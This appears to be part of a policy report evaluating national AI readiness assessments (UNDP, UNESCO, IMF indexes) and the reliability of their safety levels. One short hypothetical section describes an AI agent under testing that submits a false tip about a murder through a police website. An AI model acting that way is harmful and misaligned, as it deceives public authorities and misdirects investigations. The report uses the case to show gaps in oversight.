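The two assessments differ about the law partly because Viet Nam enacted its laws on the digital technology industry and on personal data after UNDP had presented its findings but before UNESCO's report came out. The assessors also examined different things. UNESCO's method starts from an international recommendation on ethics, so it gives credit for principles written into law. UNDP and IPS studied agencies' use of AI and found little of it.

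This difference could change the level assigned. An assessor who read only about the legal foundation in UNESCO's report might choose "systematic", because UNDP accepts weak enforcement at that level. With UNDP's findings, the same assessor would choose "opportunistic". The lower level is better supported for 2025, since UNESCO's finding of fragmented implementation also supports it. But the two organizations' findings are not fully independent, because both relied on government agencies for much of their information.

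### From findings to safeguards

The next table shows which features of a systematic level each country had, according to the latest of these public accounts.

| Feature | Guatemala | Bhutan | Mongolia | Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Recommended | Guideline on generative AI; national guidelines planned | Ethics framework still needed | Set out in law |
| Responsible body | Recommended | Planned | None reported | Committee provided for in law |
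| Funding | Recommended | No dedicated AI budget | Financing for the strategy's projects | State budget limited in 2025 |
| Records of compliance | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Correcting harm | None reported | No comprehensive accountability mechanism | None reported | Mechanisms in development |

Guatemala had the least time to act, since its early results came out in February 2026. Its government planned to write a national strategy that year, with a roadmap and a way to monitor progress. The assessors had recommended regulatory, ethical and security frameworks and safe environments for testing. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* lists safe testing among the foundations that Malawi needs too. Guatemala's safeguards would stay at "basic" if the strategy only repeated the recommendation, but giving a named office the money and authority to run such tests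 would be a real step towards the systematic level.

Bhutan's government was already drafting its strategy when BBS reported on the assessment in February 2025. In the finished document, GovTech addresses the gap in ethics with plans for national guidelines for responsible AI, a governing body, a review of existing laws and a framework for managing data. It also wants to add AI to the risk assessments under the national cybersecurity strategy, which has no explicit provisions on AI.

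GovTech sorts 24 planned uses of AI into short, medium and long term, and schedules five of them, including one in healthcare, for the first two years. It gives no dates for the guidelines or the governing body, so some systems could be in use before the rules that should cover them. The agencies responsible are only "encouraged" to analyse the risks. However, GovTech will put the planned actions into agencies' annual work plans, with performance indicators, and review them every year. An assessor could use these reviews to check whether the guidelines exist and who follows them.

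Bhutan's government aims to reach "systemic," the fourth level on Gartner's AI scale, by the end of its current five-year plan. GovTech describes this level as lasting, enterprise-wide use of AI with measurable business value. The target doesn't help with safety, because Bhutan could meet it without giving anyone a way to challenge a wrong decision. Readers could also easily confuse "systemic" with "systematic," UNDP's third level, and think Bhutan had reached that level.

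Mongolia's plans are larger, but their status is unclear. UNDP reported in December 2025 that the government had finalised its first AI and big data strategy, with dedicated financing, training for 60,000 civil servants and 50 AI systems in governance, mining and health. BABL AI's *Mongolia Launches Nationwide AI and Big Data Skills Program* (2025) reports 66 government-led projects over five years and a training agreement with Oracle. In January 2026, however, UNDP still referred to "ongoing efforts toward" a national strategy, so the government may not have formally adopted it.

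According to UNDP, the team that drafted Mongolia's strategy tested every goal by asking who might be harmed and what safeguards were needed. This is a good practice, and few governments seem to have tried it. But the team was checking its own plans, and a ministry that later buys one of the 50 systems would not necessarily have to ask the same questions. UNDP still listed a formal ethics framework among Mongolia's needs. Training could eventually help officials notice faults, but it does not require them to check for any.

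The usual first result of an AILA is a strategy, and Sri Lanka also used its assessment to write one, according to UNDP. A country needs priorities to make planned progress, but it is a problem if the government treats the strategy as evidence of a higher safety level. The strategies in Bhutan and Mongolia contain many plans for using AI, but the safeguards are mostly still to come.

Viet Nam has gone furthest because it has passed laws. At the seminar in March 2025, a science ministry official announced that the ministry was revising its AI strategy, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's ministry revamps AI strategy to enhance public sector efficiency*. In June the country issued a law on the digital technology industry, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law has four tiers of risk, from low to unacceptable, and provides for a national AI committee, according to Tomorrow.City's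 *Vietnam’s Ethical AI Approach to Digital Governance*. The government published a more detailed AI bill in October. The National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026.

It is uncertain how much the assessments contributed. UNDP had recommended rules on accountability and risk management, and the June law followed within three months. That is too little time to draft a major law from scratch, so work on it must have already begun. UNESCO's report appeared in the same month as the AI bill, so it could hardly have prompted the bill. The consultations behind both assessments may still have influenced officials. Trinh credits UNESCO's consultations with getting officials to treat AI as a matter of public policy and not just technology.

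The laws supply two features Viet Nam lacked, a common standard and a responsible body, at least on paper. They don't by themselves make the country systematic for safety. An assessor would still have to check whether the committee is working, whether agencies have placed their systems in the right tiers, and whether the courts' virtual assistants have passed any test.

The end dates in UNESCO's recommendations show which parts are likely to take longest. Trinh lists 21 recommendations, 14 of them high priority. The high-priority ones include updating the strategy by 2026, creating a national ethics committee by 2027, and completing technical and ethical standards for AI by 2030. Rules for the public purchase of AI systems and a system for monitoring AI's social and economic effects are medium priority, and both are due by 2028.

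This order puts documents and committees ahead of checks on individual systems. Purchasing rules should rank higher, because public agencies rely heavily on private suppliers and have the most influence over them before signing a contract. UNDP's three-step plan for Viet Nam has a similar weakness. It sensibly starts with choosing the right problem and testing solutions in a controlled environment, but it mentions a legal framework only in the third step, when agencies expand what has worked.

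Trinh also warns that the assessment could become a one-off, and suggests repeating it every three to five years. For safety, the first repeat should come after about three years. By late 2028 the purchasing rules should be in place, and an assessor could check whether a sample of contracts complied with them.

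## How far the scores can be trusted

Critics object that readiness scores give more credit for documents than for practice, tend to rise with a country's wealth, encourage gaming and never measure harm. They also object that the scores are based on the assumption that every country follows the same route. Most of the evidence for these objections comes from indexes and older scores in international development. Outsiders can hardly test AILA in the same way, because its public summaries don't include item-level scores.

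### Documents and practice

A government can publish an AI strategy within months, and an assessor can confirm in minutes that it exists, but finding out whether hospitals test their AI takes weeks. An assessor in a hurry will therefore give documents too much weight as evidence of safety.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) explains how this can keep a country from improving. It uses "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations, for what states do when they copy the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere but not their function. As a result, "looks like" substitutes for "does", as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock put it in a book chapter also called *Looking like a state*.

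An agency needs the trust of donors, ministers and the public. It can earn that trust through results, which are slow and uncertain, or by resembling a foreign agency they already respect. If funding depends on resemblance, managers copy foreign laws and organisation charts, and junior staff learn that following the template is safer than trying something new. Because the agency looks modern, it can survive for years without doing its job. Pritchett and colleagues call this stagnation a "capability trap".

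Mozambique, for example, scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius under the framework donors use to grade public finances. But it averaged a B for laws and procedures and a C for implementation. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In Solomon Islands, a foreign aid mission's new courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while the country had a backlog of 800 cases.

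There are similar cases in AI policy. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that Ghana's Responsible AI Office and Indonesia's AI Ethics Council, both promised in national strategies, still do not exist. Rwanda's Responsible AI Office has not opened either. Rwanda's AI policy needs an estimated US$76.5 million over five years, but by 2023 the government had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2 per cent of that.

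Mandon (2025) writes in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, that "the establishment" of Rwanda's office reinforces oversight, although the office was only a plan. The error did not affect Rwanda's score, which came from the IMF's existing data, but it shows how easily a careful researcher can mistake a plan for a working institution. An assessor who rated the responsible body from the policy alone would make the same error, and it would change the score.

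A government may leave an office unopened because it lacks money, so an unopened office doesn't prove mimicry. Chowdhury and Das credit Rwanda with real investment in other areas, including a rise in internet penetration from 26 to 62 per cent in four years. The motive hardly matters for a safety level, though, because an office that hasn't opened can't investigate anything.

Researchers have measured the gap between rules and practice most directly in business regulation. The World Bank's *Doing Business* index recorded how long it would take a firm to comply fully with a country's rules, while separate surveys asked firms what actually happened. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in Africa the official measures were "virtually uncorrelated" with firms' answers, and that the gap was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome. If AI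 rules work the same way, the gap may be wide in Bangladesh, where a new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and mandatory impact assessments but major government databases can't exchange data.

*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared official procedures with firms' reports in over 100 countries on three matters that both covered: operating permits, construction permits and imports. An assessor could do the same for AI by comparing the official approval procedure with what ten suppliers say happened the last time they sold a system to the government.

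Defenders of document-based scores can reply that a rule has to exist before anyone can enforce it, and that some delay is normal. According to Chowdhury and Das, even in the European Union only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies for the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline. It would be unfair to call a law mimicry after one year, but reasonable after three or four years without an inspection.

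The objection holds for any safety level based only on publication, such as the Digital Cooperation Organization's third answer. It is weaker when assessors have sampled files and interviewed the people who do the checks. AILA's methods allow for this, but none of the public accounts of the assessments in Guatemala, Bhutan, Mongolia and Viet Nam mentions records of compliance.

### Whether scores mostly follow wealth

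Rich countries tend to have better networks, more engineers and stronger courts, so a readiness score may add little information beyond national income. Mandon's paper contains the most useful test, although it compares scores with economic complexity instead of income. Economic complexity measures how much knowledge an economy uses, based on the variety and sophistication of what it produces. Mandon combined data on exports and research papers from 2021 and 2022 into one figure per country, from 0 to 1.

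The readiness scores came from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, which also runs from 0 to 1. Mandon then fitted a straight line through the countries:

AIPI<sub>i</sub> = α + β × ECI<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

AIPI is the country's preparedness score and ECI is its complexity. α and β are the line's intercept and slope, and ε is the gap between the actual and predicted scores. The published predictions for rich countries imply that α is about 0.295 and β about 0.508. Singapore has a complexity of 0.718, so its predicted score is 0.295 + 0.508 × 0.718 = 0.66. Its actual score is 0.80, the highest of any country.

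Across 125 countries, complexity accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores, or 70 per cent when Mandon weighted countries by population. Among 69 middle-income countries, the weighted figure was only 45 per cent. Mandon attributes this to middle-income governments having more room to choose their policies than poor ones do. A narrower range of countries often lowers the figure too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for 43 low- and lower-middle-income countries was 70 per cent.

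The differences between actual and predicted scores are large enough to matter.

| Country | Complexity | Actual score | Predicted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 0.173 | 0.552 | 0.392 | +0.160 |
| Singapore | 0.718 | 0.801 | 0.660 | +0.141 |
| Mongolia | 0.102 | 0.484 | 0.356 | +0.128 |
| Viet Nam | 0.285 | 0.482 | 0.414 | +0.068 |
| Rwanda | 0.246 | 0.437 | 0.388 | +0.049 |
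| United States | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.803 | −0.032 |
| Brazil | 0.638 | 0.501 | 0.633 | −0.132 |
| Guatemala | 0.437 | 0.390 | 0.529 | −0.139 |

Mandon calls a country an "overperformer" if its score is higher than predicted and also reaches a minimum for its income group. Mongolia exceeds its predicted score by more than Viet Nam does but doesn't get the label, because its score of 0.484 is below the 0.5 minimum for upper-middle-income countries. Mandon's appendix also mislabels Brazil as an overperformer, although the main text says the opposite and Brazil's score is far below its prediction. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual score is therefore safer than relying on the label.

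Income is a weaker predictor. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared countries' scores on seven indexes with their income per person and whether they are in Latin America or the Caribbean. Together, income and region accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the IMF's scores, 39 per cent in those of Oxford Insights, and 36 per cent in those of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers human rights and is the closest of the seven to safety. In the Global Index, doubling a country's income is associated with a score about 5.6 points higher out of 100.

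A score that rises with wealth can still be accurate, because rich countries may really be better able to regulate AI. But the score is misleading if a country gets credit for safety because it has fast networks and many graduates. The World Bank answers this objection on its development blog by stressing policy, and describes regulation and ethics as the top driver of overperformance in every income group.

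Mandon's figures don't fully support that answer. Among upper-middle-income overperformers, digital infrastructure contributed 28.8 per cent of the total score, while regulation and ethics contributed only 24.5 per cent. These percentages also describe only what makes up the scores, so they cannot show that better regulation caused a country to do well.

Nobody seems to have run a test like Mandon's on UNDP's levels. Guatemala and Mongolia are the two countries with both a UNDP score and a complexity figure. Guatemala's economy is far more complex, but UNDP gave it 2.0 and Mongolia 3.0, the reverse of the order that complexity would predict. Two countries are too few to prove much, and Mongolia's higher score probably reflects its digital services more than its safeguards.

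The objection therefore holds for overall scores and for comparisons between rich and poor countries. It is much weaker against a separate safety level based on specific checks, because a country's wealth doesn't determine whether it requires tests in its own language. General readiness is a poor substitute for that level. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the responsible AI index barely correlates with the others.

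### Gaming and tampering

A government can shape its policies to suit the indicators, or somebody can change the data. There is some evidence that governments shape their policies to suit AI indexes. The British policy institute Chatham House (2023) observes that many states have made rising in the rankings a policy goal. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI aims to put the country among the top 15 in the world, according to Levy Yeyati, who calls this kind of behaviour "investing for the index".

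Levy Yeyati also mentions Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. Publishing such a strategy would be an inexpensive way to climb an index that gives points for having one. The more cautious revised version from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), says only that flaws in the indexes "might" encourage such investment.

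*Doing Business* is the best-documented case of changed data. The World Bank (2020) had promoted it for 17 years as a way to compare business regulation and build momentum for reform. In June 2020, people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Management paused the next edition and ordered reviews and audits. The Bank ended the series on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

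The Bank had also hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The investigators found that the Bank's leaders had pressured staff to alter data, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the China data were changed, disagreed with the findings.

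An assessor's precautions against a ministry's bias would not have prevented this, because the pressure came from inside the organisation that published the scores. The case also weakens one of Mandon's reasons for preferring the IMF's index to the one from Oxford Insights, which is that a multilateral institution faces more scrutiny than a private firm. The World Bank is also multilateral, and the improper changes for China were in a published edition for more than two years before anyone reported them.

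UNDP does not rank countries in its AI assessments, so a government has less to gain from a small increase in its score. Some gaming also does good. A ministry may set up a telephone line for AI complaints only because an assessor will ask about it, but people can still use the line if somebody answers. Gaming does most harm when an easy item earns as much credit as a valuable one, as when a published guideline counts for as much as a year of testing.

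There is no known case of tampering with an AILA. But UNDP often helps a government write its AI strategy after assessing it, and an organisation that hopes to keep working with a ministry has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. UNDP could reduce the risk by publishing the answer to each item, the evidence for it and a dated record of every change after the first draft. Without these, readers cannot check whether anyone tampered with the score.

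### One ladder for every country

A five-level scale suggests that every country should take the same steps in the same order. In the regulation row of UNDP's Digital Development Compass, for example, a country drafts digital laws, then passes them, then enforces them strongly. A country that protects people in some other way has no obvious place in that row.

Pritchett and colleagues write that hardly any development professionals still believe all countries follow one path, and most readily say that context matters. Yet large agencies continue to import designs that worked elsewhere and try to speed up their adoption. The researchers accept that this is right for some problems, such as supplying vaccines, but say it works badly where a service depends on many individual judgements by local staff.

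Some AI safety work, such as testing for leaks of personal data, can be much the same in Oslo and Lagos, but deciding whether a benefits tool treats people fairly requires knowledge of local law, languages and family arrangements. Levy Yeyati criticizes indexes that apply one framework to both Norway and Nigeria, and proposes a common core with optional modules that each country would choose to match its priorities. Such modules would suit national planning, but if safety were optional, a government could avoid scrutiny by leaving it out.

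Officials and others in Trinidad and Tobago told UNDP that they could use procurement to govern AI without waiting for regulation. A ministry can write its requirements into the contract and question the supplier before signing. The country would get little credit for this on a scale whose first step is legislation. But a contract that lets a ministry inspect a system and switch it off may protect people better than an unenforced law.

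Contracts bind only the supplier and don't help someone whom a bank's AI has wrongly refused a loan. A small state may also have little bargaining power. Drawing on his experience as a minister of state in the Maldives, Shareef points out in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small country buying a digital identity system may have only two credible suppliers.

The best argument for keeping ordered levels is that some steps have to come before others. Chowdhury and Das want governments to begin with data systems that work together, one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants before they use AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. Shareef proposes five requirements for AI systems in public services, including a human reviewer who can overturn a decision and advance notice of changes to a model. A government would meet a baseline with the capacity it has and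 take on more as that capacity grew.

These proposals order institutions by what they can manage, so they also protect against moving up too fast. Pritchett and colleagues call it "premature load bearing" when outsiders give a new organisation more than it can handle, and it fails and people lose faith in the reform. Shareef reports that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff. If the next level required such an authority to review every public AI system in the country, it would probably approve systems without properly checking them.

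The levels are still useful for describing how consistently a country applies its safeguards, but they are a poor guide to what it should do next. An assessor can avoid most of the problem by asking what each safeguard is meant to achieve and giving equal credit to any law, standard contract or procurement form that achieves it.

### Whether a higher level means less harm

The trust and safety part of AILA evaluates whether a country is, in UNDP's words, "equipped" to anticipate and respond to risks, not whether it prevents harm. No published study appears to link higher readiness levels, from UNDP or anyone else, with fewer AI incidents or better handling of them. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because most readers will assume that people are safer in a country with a higher level.

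Education in India shows why the assumption needs testing. In 1996, researchers surveyed rural schools in several states and found that 48 per cent of teachers were absent. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, teachers and training. Enrolment rose and many school buildings improved, so a score based on resources would have gone up. Pritchett and colleagues report that when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 per cent.

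A study of AI incidents would be hard to do well because countries with good reporting systems record more of what goes wrong, so the safest can look the most dangerous. Suppose one country has 200 harmful incidents a year and detects 5 per cent of them, while another has 100 and detects 40 per cent. The first would record 10 incidents and the second 40, although the second had half as many. A country where most AI projects are dormant, as in Viet Nam, may also have few incidents because few systems are running.

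A study could also easily miss a real but modest benefit, because few countries have been assessed. With the 26 assessments that UNDP has completed and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link between levels and incidents only if the correlation were about 0.53 or stronger. Ten more assessments are under way, which would bring the total to 36 countries and lower the required correlation to about 0.45.

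Measuring how well countries handle incidents would be more practical. With a government's permission, researchers could send 20 realistic test complaints about AI decisions to public bodies and record how many got an answer, how long the answers took and whether anyone corrected the fault. If countries at the systematic level did no better than opportunistic ones, UNDP would have good reason to rewrite its descriptors.

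A safety level is evidence of preparation, but any claim that it predicts less harm is still a guess, because nobody has yet shown which AI safeguards work at national level. Defenders can fairly reply that serious incidents are rare and that checking preparation is reasonable in the meantime, just as people judge a fire brigade by its equipment and training before a fire. That comparison is limited, however, because people have tested fire engines against fires for a long time.

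### AI that acts on a public body from outside

A hypothetical case shows what an assessment of institutions can miss. Suppose a US company is testing an AI agent with internet access, and the agent submits a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Two months pass before anyone discovers its source and tells the police.

The United States does well on readiness indexes, and its IMF score of 0.771 is the third highest of the 125 countries in Mandon's study. But the facts behind such a score would do little to shorten the delay. The police in this example have not bought the agent or chosen to use it, so a purchasing rule, an impact assessment or a list of the city's AI systems would not cover it. A route for reporting AI incidents would not help much either, because the police would first have to realise that an AI system had sent the tip, and they would depend on the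 developer to find out and tell them.

Most safety items are about AI that a public body uses, but in this example the AI acts on a public body from outside. An assessor should add a question about whether developers must notify public bodies of such actions, how quickly, and who would receive the notice. For a country that hosts no major developer, the answer may depend on foreign law.

### UNDP's change of approach

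UNDP has already moved away from comparing countries. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, published on 6 July 2026, looks for patterns in how AI enters public systems and markets, and gives no ranking or combined scores. The countries it covers are those whose governments had asked for an assessment and where one fitted UNDP's programme, so UNDP does not present them as a statistically representative sample.

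This restraint is sensible because governments that ask for an assessment are probably more interested in AI than those that don't, so an average of their scores would be a poor guide to developing countries in general. The restraint also makes the single numbers in national reports look odd. If 26 scores are not suitable for ranking or averaging, a government should be careful about announcing its own 2.0 or 3.0 as an achievement.

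*Small States, Big Signals*, which UNDP published on the same day, raises a problem for AILA's structure. If key decisions happen in procurement, contracts and software updates, an assessor who looks for safety only in the Regulation & Ethics pillar could miss them. For example, the assessor could overlook a contract that determines whether a hospital is allowed to test its software, because AI in public services belongs to a different pillar.

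UNDP argues that accountability is much harder to add once a system has become part of how a government works. A published level may be a year old when someone reads it, and a supplier can change a model overnight. A government would probably learn more about safety from an annual check of the most important contracts than from a new overall score every three years.

UNDP still uses assessments, and now calls readiness a "diagnostic tool". An assessment can be useful without a grade, but the grade is the part ministers and journalists are most likely to repeat.

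### What the assessments are good for

The process of scoring a country's readiness is a stronger reason to do an assessment than the scores themselves. UNDP describes its tool as a structured way for governments to identify strengths, gaps and priorities. Ministries often disagree about what is wrong. For example, the digital agency may blame a lack of computing power, while the justice ministry blames a lack of laws. A shared list of findings gives them something specific to argue about.

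An assessment is also a reason to bring people together. In Mauritius, UNDP helped the government consult a wide range of groups and plan how to adopt AI in priority sectors. In Rwanda, UNDP's trust and safety work revealed a need for clearer coordination on AI risks, including on who should escalate them. That finding is more useful for safety than a score would be, because it identifies a problem the government can fix. It is consistent with Chowdhury and Das's report that the Responsible AI Office has yet to open.

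Neither of these benefits requires an accurate score. A workshop that rates a country 2.4 when the correct score is 2.0 can still reveal that nobody there tests medical AI. The assessment may therefore be worth doing even if the government never uses the score.

UNDP calls Mongolia's 2025 assessment a "baseline evaluation", which implies that someone will repeat it and compare the results. The comparison will be meaningful only if the second team asks the same questions, accepts the same kinds of evidence and uses the same cut-offs. UNDP has already changed AILA's pillars once. Mongolia would do better to track a few plain facts, such as how many public AI systems have passed a test, than to wait to see whether its score rises from 3.0 to 3.3.

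Defenders are therefore right about the process but only partly right about the score. Their argument is also weaker for safety than for other subjects, because the people AI has harmed are often absent from the workshops, and a diagnosis shared by officials and software companies may still be wrong.

### A checklist for reading a published level

A reader can answer most of these questions from the assessment report and a few searches.

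- **Which tool and edition produced the level?** For the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2025), Oxford Insights changed its central question, which in earlier editions was how ready a government was to use AI in public services. A country's rank may have moved for that reason alone.
- **Does safety have its own level?** If not, the overall level says very little about it.
- **Which harms and systems did the assessors leave out?** Look especially for AI that acts on public bodies from outside, and for systems that arrived in software updates.
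- **Who answered the questions, and who paid?** A ministry that rates itself has an interest in the result.
- **What did the assessors see?** "We examined 20 purchase files" is much better evidence than "officials confirmed".
- **Do the offices named in the report exist?** Check for a director, staff, a budget and at least one decision.
- **How close is the score to a cut-off, and does it depend on other countries' results?** One changed answer, or another country's progress, may be enough to move the level.
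- **How do countries with similar incomes score?** A comparison with Singapore is rarely informative for a poor country.
- **How old is the evidence?** Find the date of the interviews, which may be a year or more before publication.
- **Has anyone measured what happened to people?** An error rate or the average time to correct a wrong decision is worth more than another descriptor.
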